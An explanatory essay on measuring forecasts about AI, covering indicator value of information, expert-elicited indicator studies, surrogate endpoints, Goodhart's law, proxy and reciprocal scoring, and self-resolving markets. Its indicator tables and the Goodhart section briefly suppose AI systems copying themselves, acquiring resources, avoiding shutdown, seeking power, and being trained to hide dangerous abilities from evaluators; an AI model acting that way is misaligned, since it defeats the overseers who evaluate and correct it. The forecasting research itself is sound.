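The forecaster's initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It rises to 0.2304 if the indicator appears, because 36% is closer to 50% than 20% is, and falls to 0.0384 if it doesn't. The average is 0.1344, so the indicator reduces uncertainty by 16% on average. This expected reduction is one way to measure an indicator's value of information.

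An event that would change the forecast a lot can be a less useful stand-in than one that would change it moderately, because it may be very unlikely to happen. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening if the outcome is coming and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the forecast from 20% to 93%. But the chance of seeing it is only about 1%, and its absence would hardly change the forecast, so on average checking for it removes less than 4% of the uncertainty.

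### When an indicator can separate two forecasters

An indicator can change two people's forecasts without settling which of them is the better forecaster. Suppose Ann gives the outcome a 20% chance and Ben gives it 60%, and both think the indicator has a 90% chance of appearing if the outcome is going to happen and a 40% chance if it isn't. Ann then gives the indicator a 50% chance of appearing, and Ben gives it 70%. If it appears, Ben gave 1.4 times as much probability to what happened, which is some evidence that he is the better forecaster. If it doesn't, Ann gave about 1.7 times as much, which is some evidence that she is.

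Suppose Ben thinks the indicator has a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome is coming and 35% if it isn't. His overall probability for the indicator is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 50%, the same as Ann's. If it appears, her probability for the outcome moves to 36% and his moves to 72%, but neither predicted the indicator better. An indicator is evidence about which forecaster to trust only if they gave it different probabilities.

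People who disagree about the distant future often agree about the near future. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often made similar short-term forecasts but disagreed about extinction. They did differ on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer.

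### Asking experts for indicators

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a systematic way to find indicators. The later outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. They usually named one event for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

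A team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts, along with judgments from colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered some of them. For each event, people gave its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened.

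McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by the share of uncertainty that each would remove on average. Their measure uses the log score instead of p(1 − p). By this measure, the accounting indicator would remove 18%. These were some of the highest-scoring questions:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response hardly reduces the danger | 6.3% | Not asked |
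| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, the internet, or their money, homes or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, computing spending is high, experts find it very hard to make AI safe, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
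| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably acting as people intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The ranking is fragile. With so few people, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The second question's 3.6% comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The top question had failed the one-minute screening, and the researchers later restored it.

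People can also read the same event in opposite ways. If no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would be more worried, but the superforecasters would on average be slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that nobody had built AI that capable, aligned or not.

The experts' questions about 2030 removed an average of 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for those about 2050 to 2070, which is discouraging for anyone who wants early evidence. The superforecasters showed no clear difference between the two periods. Several indicators together can be more useful than one. When superforecasters considered four of the leading questions at once, they said they would be about 11 times as worried if all four events happened, and about a third as worried if none did.

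McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular ones from forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored 0.00%. The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had already helped screen out many weaker ones, while the researchers chose the rival questions for their popularity. The sites also weren't trying to find indicators of extinction. Still, the result suggests that popular forecasting questions may provide little information about the risk of extinction.

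All these scores depend on what people think they would later believe, and many of the superforecasters' first answers were incoherent. Some implied that the indicator and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. The researchers suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would.

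### What would bring two camps closer together?

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. After eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several people attributed their changes to the news, not to the debate.

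The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. These were among the events that would worry both groups more:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
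| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and stay at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and needn't fit together exactly.)

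The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, did most to reduce the expected disagreement. It was the best such question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one concerned person and one skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose forecasts of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%:

- If METR finds these abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap grows to about 30 points.
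- If it doesn't, Blake moves to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, so the gap shrinks to about 19 points.

The researchers combine the pair's probabilities for the event into 22% and report an expected gap of 21.5 points, down from 22.7. (The rounded figures give about 21.7.) Learning the answer to the best question they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average, mostly because Yael would worry less if the event didn't happen.

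Other questions mattered to only one camp. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would forecast 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't move. Skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters changed their minds. Some popular topics moved neither median, including whether the US government would require tests of AI before release and whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

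Some of this disagreement may come from people imagining different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture an AI resisting a powerful government's attempt to turn it off, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. A good indicator question describes the event precisely enough that both people picture the same thing.

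### A question that seems to have resolved early

The participants also forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. A panel of researchers would have to confirm that AI supplied the key parts of a solution. After the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results of 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes.

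The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.64, so the skeptics did better, even though faster progress than expected might seem to favour the concerned group. A single question to which people gave about ten minutes is weak evidence, but the result shows why a checker needs each side's actual forecasts, not just a general idea of which side is more impressed by AI.

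By the participants' own estimates, this major AI achievement should hardly change their views on catastrophe either. The median concerned participant had forecast a 20% risk if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The median skeptic had forecast 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively.

The question about METR resolves at the end of 2030, and people could disagree about what its wording means. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would count as evading shutdown if its copies could restart one another, or only if it could break into secure computing clusters. The second task is much harder, so the answer could depend on which reading is used.

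### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have long used proxies for outcomes. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so they often measure something sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call such a measure a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate can be closely correlated with the true outcome and still mislead. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors once gave them drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs on patients whose irregular heartbeats had already decreased in response to treatment, and found that the drugs increased deaths. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

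In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out conditions for a valid surrogate. It must predict the true outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the second condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once doctors know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received shouldn't change their prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because patients with equally steady heartbeats had different chances of dying depending on whether they were taking the drugs.

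An indicator can help to predict an outcome without causing it, as a barometer does with rain, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their experts to causal indicators. But pushing the barometer's needle towards "fair" doesn't change the weather, so correlation is good enough for forecasting only while the indicator keeps moving for the same reasons as before.

For an AI benchmark, Z is whatever raised the score, such as a more capable model, practice on similar problems, more attempts at each question or leaked answers. Prentice's condition requires that two models with the same score be equally likely to lead to the later outcome, however they got that score.

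### From FrontierMath to open problems

FrontierMath was a better indicator of mathematical research ability than many people expected. Its problems have known answers, so a model could do well on them without being able to discover anything new, and Todd was among those who expected a larger gap between the two abilities. But AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, only nine months after the best FrontierMath score was about 41%.

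The best score that month was 94%, so someone waiting for a near-perfect score would have had little warning. The rise in the best score during 2025, when models were still failing most of the problems, was the more useful signal.

This sequence supports using hard mathematics benchmarks as indicators, but it doesn't establish Prentice's condition. Models, computing budgets and the effort companies put into mathematics all changed during the same period. A better test would take models with similar FrontierMath scores but different training and give each the same open problems and computing budget. If their success rates differed greatly, the score would be missing something important. The results would have to include failures, because companies are much more likely to announce a solved problem than an unsuccessful attempt.

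### From benchmark scores to the economy

Benchmark scores have been a much worse guide to economic effects. AI now does extremely well on tests of programming, mathematics and expert knowledge, but the measured effects on productivity and employment have so far been small.

Simple arithmetic helps explain the gap. Suppose AI saved a fifth of the time in the 5.7% of US work hours that it assisted in 2025. That would free only about 1.1% of all work hours (0.057 × 0.2), even if the models had perfect benchmark scores. Productivity would rise by less if people spent some of that time checking the AI's work, or if the tasks they finished sooner weren't the ones holding up production. Employment might not change if companies used the time to produce more.

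A benchmark measures only the beginning of this process, so a high score may be necessary for a large economic effect but is far from sufficient. Two models with identical scores could have very different economic effects if one is cheaper, makes fewer unpredictable mistakes or fits more easily into existing software. Regulations and customers' trust also influence the effect.

Revenue is closer to the economic outcome, since people usually pay for something they expect to use. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of their customers are abroad. Revenue can therefore grow extremely fast for a while without much visible effect on national productivity. Revenue also measures productivity only indirectly, because customers may gain much more than they pay, or may be paying for experiments that fail.

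Small economic effects so far could mean that benchmarks are poor indicators of economic change, or that the change takes longer than people expected. These explanations are hard to tell apart unless forecasters say in advance how long they expect the change to take. For example, a forecaster might predict that within three years of AI becoming able to reliably do a certain kind of office work, productivity in an industry that relies on that work will rise by at least 5%, and that the indicator will have failed if it doesn't.

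Indicators closer to the outcome tend to be more informative, but they arrive later. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year. It removed about 9% of the median participant's uncertainty, but its deadline was 2070. As a compromise, forecasters can follow several indicators in order, such as test scores, successful trials in real workplaces, the share of hours in which people use AI, and finally output per hour. If test scores keep rising while workplace results stay flat, forecasters can see that the gains on tests are not carrying over to workplaces.

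### When developers aim for the indicator

An indicator can stop working because people care about it. In the accounting example, suppose AI companies start paying large firms to let AI complete tax returns, for publicity. The indicator still has a 90% chance of appearing if the outcome is coming, but its chance of appearing otherwise rises from 40% to 80%. Seeing it now raises the forecast from 20% to only 22%, but a forecaster who kept using the old figures would raise it to 36%. The share of uncertainty the indicator removes falls from 16% to about 1%.

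This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. AI benchmarks are especially vulnerable because developers use them to guide training and to advertise their models. Training on difficult mathematics may make a model better at mathematics in general, in which case a higher score is still good evidence. But training on questions that closely resemble the test is more likely to raise only the score.

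Forecasters can check whether a gain on a famous benchmark reflects real progress by comparing it with the gain on new, unpublished tests of the same skill. If a model gains 30 points on the famous test and 5 on equally difficult new ones, most of the gain probably won't carry over to real work. Forecasters can also choose indicators that are hard to fake, such as customers renewing large contracts after a year of use.

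Developers have the opposite incentive with indicators of danger. They would rather METR not find that their models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and they might train the models in ways that hide these abilities without removing them. A "no" in 2030 would then be less reassuring than the concerned group assumed when it forecast a lower risk after a "no".

A "yes" is also hard to interpret, because people would respond to it. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected such a finding to lead to stronger safeguards. Some concerned participants said it would make them less worried, since it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities. The finding could therefore be evidence both that the models are dangerous and that oversight is working. To separate the two, forecasters could estimate the risk of catastrophe twice, once assuming that METR's finding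 leads to strict new safeguards and once assuming that it doesn't.

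## Using other forecasters' judgments as stand-ins for the outcome

An indicator may take years to appear, but other people's forecasts are available straight away. If someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2031, a checker can compare that figure with a hundred other forecasts. Checkers can also make this comparison for questions that observation can never answer, such as how fast AI would have advanced under a law that no government passed. However, the other forecasters may be wrong too.

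### Scoring against a crowd

Past accuracy predicts a forecaster's future accuracy more consistently than anything else, as Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) explain in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. But building a record takes time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organiser with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. An organiser can't do this quickly with questions about 2031, because the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

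Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, suggest a quicker method. They take the ordinary quadratic score and replace the outcome with a crowd's estimate, c. In the Brier version, a forecaster who says p gets

(p − c)².

Suppose the true probability is q, and the crowd's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is too high about as much as it is too low and equals q on average. The expected score is then

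(p − q)² + Var(c).

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). In both formulas the first term is the penalty for error, and the second is the same for everyone who answers the question. The two scores therefore rank forecasters in the same order on average, even if the crowd never gives exactly the right probability.

A good proxy score can also separate forecasters much faster than outcomes can. When Ann says 60%, Ben says 40% and 55% of the events happen, they need about 384 resolved questions before Ann's expected lead is statistically significant. Against a crowd estimate, the difference between their scores is

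(0.6 − c)² − (0.4 − c)² = 0.2 − 0.4c.

If c averages 55%, this comes to −0.02, the same lead for Ann as before. If c also has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.04 per question, compared with 0.2 when they use outcomes. They then need (1.96 × 0.04/0.02)², or about 15 questions, assuming the crowd's errors on different questions are independent.

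If the crowd is too pessimistic and its estimates average 45%, the expected difference becomes 0.2 − 0.18 = +0.02, so Ben seems better by exactly as much as Ann really is. Asking more questions would make the checker more confident that Ben is better. In general, if the crowd has a bias of b, the expected score is (p − q − b)² + Var(c), and people who share the bias get the best scores.

### How well proxy scores find the better forecaster

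Witkowski and colleagues don't use the crowd's plain average, m, because averages tend to be too cautious. They push it away from 50% with the formula

m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 70% into 84%. To see why this can help, imagine a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, and both see heads. Each should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads. But someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%, so the average of the two forecasts is too low.

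If both people had watched the same toss, 68% would have been right, and raising it would have been a mistake. People who forecast AI are often in this position, because they read the same benchmark results and announcements. A formula that works well for geopolitics may therefore make a crowd's AI forecasts too extreme.

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on forecasts from 2013–14 by 426 people in the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions and drew two sets of 30 questions for each pair. They used real outcomes to determine which forecaster did better on one set, then checked whether the same person scored better on the other. This happened 71% of the time with Brier scores and 65% of the time with proxy scores.

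The winner over 30 questions may just be lucky. If the truly better forecaster wins on each set of questions with probability a, the winners on two sets scored on outcomes will match with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71% implies that a is about 82%. By the same reasoning, the better forecaster won about 73% of the time under proxy scores. The researchers point out that this is 89% of the success rate of real scores, but a coin toss would achieve 61% of that rate. Proxy scores beat the coin toss by 23 percentage points and real scores beat it by 32, so the proxies gave about 72% of the benefit.

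The proxy scores did slightly better than real ones when there were four or fewer questions, because they are less noisy. A proxy score on 30 questions that were still open was as good as a real score on 30 other questions at predicting who would eventually do better on the open ones. An organiser who knows nothing about a group of new forecasters could therefore use proxy scores to decide whose answers to give more weight.

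As questions resolve, the organiser can replace their proxy scores with real ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 methods for scoring answers that nobody can check, describes a test of this mixture on two old tournaments. The mixed scores predicted forecasters' skill better than scores from resolved questions alone, but the advantage shrank as more questions resolved. The proxy scores predicted skill extremely well in one tournament and barely worked in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

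### Reciprocal scoring

Proxy scores can also motivate people to work on questions that will take decades to resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a contest for this purpose:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. Divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
4. Pay each person more the closer they come to that median.

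The best way to predict the other team's answer is to look for the truth as hard as everyone expects that team to look, so teams that expect each other to be lazy have a reason to be lazy too.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. There are three equilibria, situations in which nobody can gain by changing their own answer alone:

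- All three answer 0.
- All three answer 100 million.
- All three answer 500 million.

The organiser wants the third equilibrium, in which the forecasters answer 500 million, but doesn't know that this is the careful answer and so can't tell which of the three has occurred. If Anna always works out the careful answer, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, then answering 0 or 100 million can no longer win, and 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

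This solution assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer. That is clearly false for some of the most important questions about AI. After eight weeks of debate, the two camps that Rosenberg and colleagues studied still had median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for the probability of an existential catastrophe. If people from the two camps were on opposite teams, each would win by reporting what the other camp believes, and the organiser would learn little about what anyone thinks is true.

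Bad equilibria also occur in practice. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people repeatedly reported a simple private signal and earned money according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, and they were less truthful than people paid a fixed fee. But coordination was unusually easy in that game and honesty took no effort, which gave the fixed fee an advantage it would lose on a hard forecasting question.

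A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article has another reason to ignore it if they think the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one reader won't move a team's median much without persuading teammates, so team members also need to share what they find. An engineer with confidential knowledge of an unreleased model can't rely on larger teams and sharing, because the other team may have no legal way to learn about the model.

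### Does it produce accurate forecasts?

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained. The researchers randomly told each participant one of three ways that five of them could win $100: having the best Brier scores, coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, or luck. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

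The researchers measured squared errors and rescaled them so that the control group's average was zero. More negative numbers are better:

| Group | Median score for central forecasts | Median score for full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Control (prizes by luck) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring was about as good as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. For full distributions, Brier scoring was better (p = 0.03), and reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by only about two thirds as much. This difference could matter for AI forecasts, where a small chance of very fast progress may be more important than the median.

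The second comparison is flawed, though, because its error measure penalises people for reporting their uncertainty. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the researchers added up the squared distance of each one from the outcome. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has a total error of 1,125, while someone who gave 80 five times has an error of only 125. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and no wider on the other two, so part of its lead may come from narrower ranges rather than better judgment.

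Lehmann raises a more basic problem. The proposal requires participants to predict one another, but the study's participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably trusted to be nearly right and who were themselves trying to predict the real outcomes. The study is good evidence that people will work hard to match a skilled panel, but it provides much less evidence about two teams that have only each other's forecasts to predict.

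The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen accurate forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted various policies. Asking about immediate adoption avoids the common mistake of confusing a policy's effects with the conditions that led to it. If governments order people to wear masks only when an epidemic is severe, deaths may be higher when they do, even if masks save lives. A question about deaths from AI "if governments restrict AI" would have the same problem if a disaster were the most likely reason for restrictions.

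The teams ranked the 13 policies and combinations of policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters thought that a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. (The order in the study was stricter than most real ones.)

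The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Nobody could have detected these errors from the forecasters' agreement about the policies.

### The Bayesian truth serum

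Reciprocal scoring pays people to say what others will say. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward people for giving their own opinions, even unpopular ones. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for their own answer to a multiple-choice question and for the percentage of people they expect to give each answer. People earn points for predicting those percentages accurately, and they also earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

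ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. People who hold an opinion should therefore give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it.

Suppose we ask a large group of AI researchers whether a new training method will still be in use in five years. They all agree beforehand that the method is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that 60% of them will like it if it is strong and 20% if it is weak. A researcher who likes it thinks it has a 75% chance of being strong, and predicts that 50% will say yes (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). One who dislikes it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being strong, and predicts 33%.

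If everyone is honest, the scores for each answer will be:

| Answer | Score if the method is strong | Score if it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

The researcher who likes the method expects to score about 0.11 (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no. The one who dislikes it expects 0.05 by saying no and −0.28 by saying yes. Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, even though nobody checks whether the method lasts.

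The calculation works only if everyone started with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have noticed since. But people who disagree about AI often start from very different assumptions about how technology develops. The method also needs a large group and answers that are categories rather than probabilities, and people can still collude.

There is little evidence that the truth serum itself works. In most of the studies Lehmann reviews, the researchers didn't explain the scoring and just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. This promise usually made people more honest, but it might have done so under any scoring rule. In one better experiment, people saw their scores without any such promise, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

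The example closest to AI forecasting is less encouraging. Experts chose among seven ranges for future energy prices. For oil in Australia, those who predicted a rise of 11–25% and those who predicted more than 50% got high scores, while those who chose the range in between got a negative score. These scores can't reflect how close each forecast is to the actual price, because the middle forecast can't be further from it than both of the others. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for use in science, policy or business.

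### Markets that settle themselves

Ordinary prediction markets pay out when an event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays out according to its own final forecast. It works like this:

1. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before giving a probability.
2. After each turn, the market closes with some fixed probability. At 5%, for example, it would last 20 turns on average.
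3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. Each earlier forecaster earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs, but the last few receive a fixed fee.

If the previous forecast was p and the new one is s, the payment is

r ln(s/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

Suppose Ann raises the forecast from 40% to 60%. If the market closes at 70%, she earns 0.16, and if it closes at 30%, she loses 0.16. People who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, because ln 1 = 0. This removes the reward for the low-effort equilibrium in the pandemic example, where three people could win a prize by all answering 0.

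The last forecaster is a reasonable judge because they have seen everyone else's forecasts. Paying the last few forecasters a fixed fee protects against manipulation. If Ann knew that only one person would follow her, she could profit by misleading that person. When many people follow, each with their own information, one false forecast has little effect on the final one.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone is perfectly rational, starts with the same beliefs and has information that is independent given the true outcome. The last condition is a serious problem for AI forecasts. If twenty people in a row have read the same flawed report, the twentieth knows hardly more than the first, but the market will still close at a confident figure and pay those who moved the forecast towards it.

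Lehmann also doubts simpler markets in which traders buy and sell an asset that pays its own closing price. Such an asset has no underlying value, so its price is in effect a bubble, and traders have no reason to be honest except that people generally prefer to be. In one experiment with play money, such a market was as accurate as an ordinary one at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But very few participants passed a test on the rules, and they may not have realised how the two markets differed. In another experiment, with 78 participants, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one. None of the markets beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little relevant knowledge.

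### Letting a panel decide

Organisers can also keep an ordinary question and appoint a panel to answer it when it comes due. This is called intersubjective resolution, because the judgment of a named group of people settles the question. It is useful when a literal reading of the question would give a misleading answer. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI could become superhuman at the board game Othello by playing only against itself. If the technology arrived but nobody tried it on Othello, the literal answer would be no. A council of AI researchers could instead judge whether a team with a given budget could have done it.

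A council can also decide whether two versions of a benchmark are comparable, or whether a system learned a skill itself or relied on rules that programmers wrote. Karger and colleagues (2022) go further in their plan for contests about existential risk, which would have forecasters predict one another's judgments of how insightful an explanation is or how much a policy would reduce a risk.

The panel's members need to be independent of the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the same experts who forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists will also vote on whether it does. An expert who publicly predicted 2050 may be reluctant to admit in 2030 that it has already arrived. One vote among hundreds hardly matters, but many voters have made similar predictions and could share that reluctance. A separate panel that hadn't seen the forecasts would avoid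 this problem, though its members would probably have published their own opinions.

### When a vote share became a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but Murphy and colleagues originally reported this figure as the average expert's probability that the scenario would happen.

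A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, noticed the error, and the blogger titotal analysed it in detail. The report and its footnotes had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
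- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert believes the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, although the expert's own forecast is still 23%.

The third question is harder still. If the expert expects 90% of panellists to vote for "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the average share is again 36%, but the actual share would not be 36% in either case. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Few people are likely to work this out during a survey, especially when the question takes up more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

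After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, explaining that it wanted forecasts it could score and that it trusts the panel's collective judgment more than any single expert's. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

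The new wording accurately describes what LEAP asked, but it doesn't show what the experts believed, because nobody knows which of the three questions each person answered. titotal suggests asking people first for their own probability, which shows what they think, and then for the probability that the panel will choose each scenario, which can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its 2026 question about AGI for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, which is a clear yes-or-no event.

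The choice of scenarios can also distort the results if even the slowest one is faster than some forecasters expect. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can only choose "slow", so a large vote for it wouldn't show that its predictions had come true.

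### Errors that everyone shares

All these methods measure how much forecasters disagree, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose each person's error is the sum of an error everyone shares, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an independent personal error, with a standard deviation of 10. If two teams of 50 each average their forecasts, the personal errors largely cancel out, so the averages will typically differ by only about 2 points (√2 × 10/√50). Yet both will typically be about 15 points from the truth. Recruiting more people would shrink the gap between the averages but wouldn't reduce the shared error.

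Experts and superforecasters have both underestimated AI benchmark scores. Proxy scoring would have given worse scores to the forecasters who were less wrong. Compared with his panel's forecasts, Todd's prediction of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro would have looked too optimistic, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

One remedy is to correct the stand-in for its known errors. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which do this. Say a panel recognises only 70% of the milestones that have really arrived but never announces one falsely, and Ann gave a milestone an 80% chance. If it has arrived, her Brier score should be 0.04. Using the panel's verdict would give her 0.04 with a probability of 70% and 0.64 with a probability of 30%, which averages 0.22. The corrected rule keeps 0.64 for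 a "no" but changes the score for a "yes" to

(0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64)/0.7 = −0.217.

Her average is then 0.7 × (−0.217) + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.04, as it should be.

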